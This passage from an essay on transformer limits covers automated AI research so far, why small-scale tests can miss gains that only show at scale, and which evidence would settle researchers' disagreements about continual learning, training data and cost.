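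Automated AI research has produced modest discoveries so far. In March 2026 Karpathy let an agent run about 700 experiments on a small language model over two days. It found about 20 changes that together cut training time by 11%, mostly better settings and fixes for details he had overlooked. In 2025 Yixiu Liu and colleagues reported that an automated system had run 1,773 experiments and found 106 promising forms of linear attention, but tested them only in small models.

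Small tests are a particular problem here, because a better architecture may show its value only at scale. In Gundlach's experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until compute grows as well. Some flaws also appear only after post-training, as the Qwen team found. An agent would therefore need to test its best ideas in large, complete training runs, and those compete for the same scarce chips as everything else.

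AI systems may well find a better architecture, since they can test far more ideas than people can. But the evidence doesn't support relying on them to get past a limit. So far, AI agents have mostly improved designs that people gave them, and they are weakest at deciding which unpromising ideas deserve an expensive trial.

### What the disagreements are about

Few of these disputes are strictly about architecture. The clearest architectural dispute is whether a transformer can keep learning after deployment without losing what it knows. Sutton and Anthropic disagree on this, and Hassabis is somewhere in between. LeCun's case is mostly about data and the training target. Marcus and Karpathy are concerned about unreliability, which Karpathy thinks a decade of ordinary work can fix. Ord's argument is economic and would apply to any architecture whose costs rose as steeply.

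Different evidence would therefore test each position. A language model that learned a job over several months would remove much of Sutskever's and Hassabis's doubt, even if it were still a transformer. Ord could still reply that each further step costs too much. A world model that learned household tasks from video and a few hours of practice would support LeCun's choice of data, but if it were built from transformer layers, as V-JEPA 2 is, it would also be another success for the transformer.
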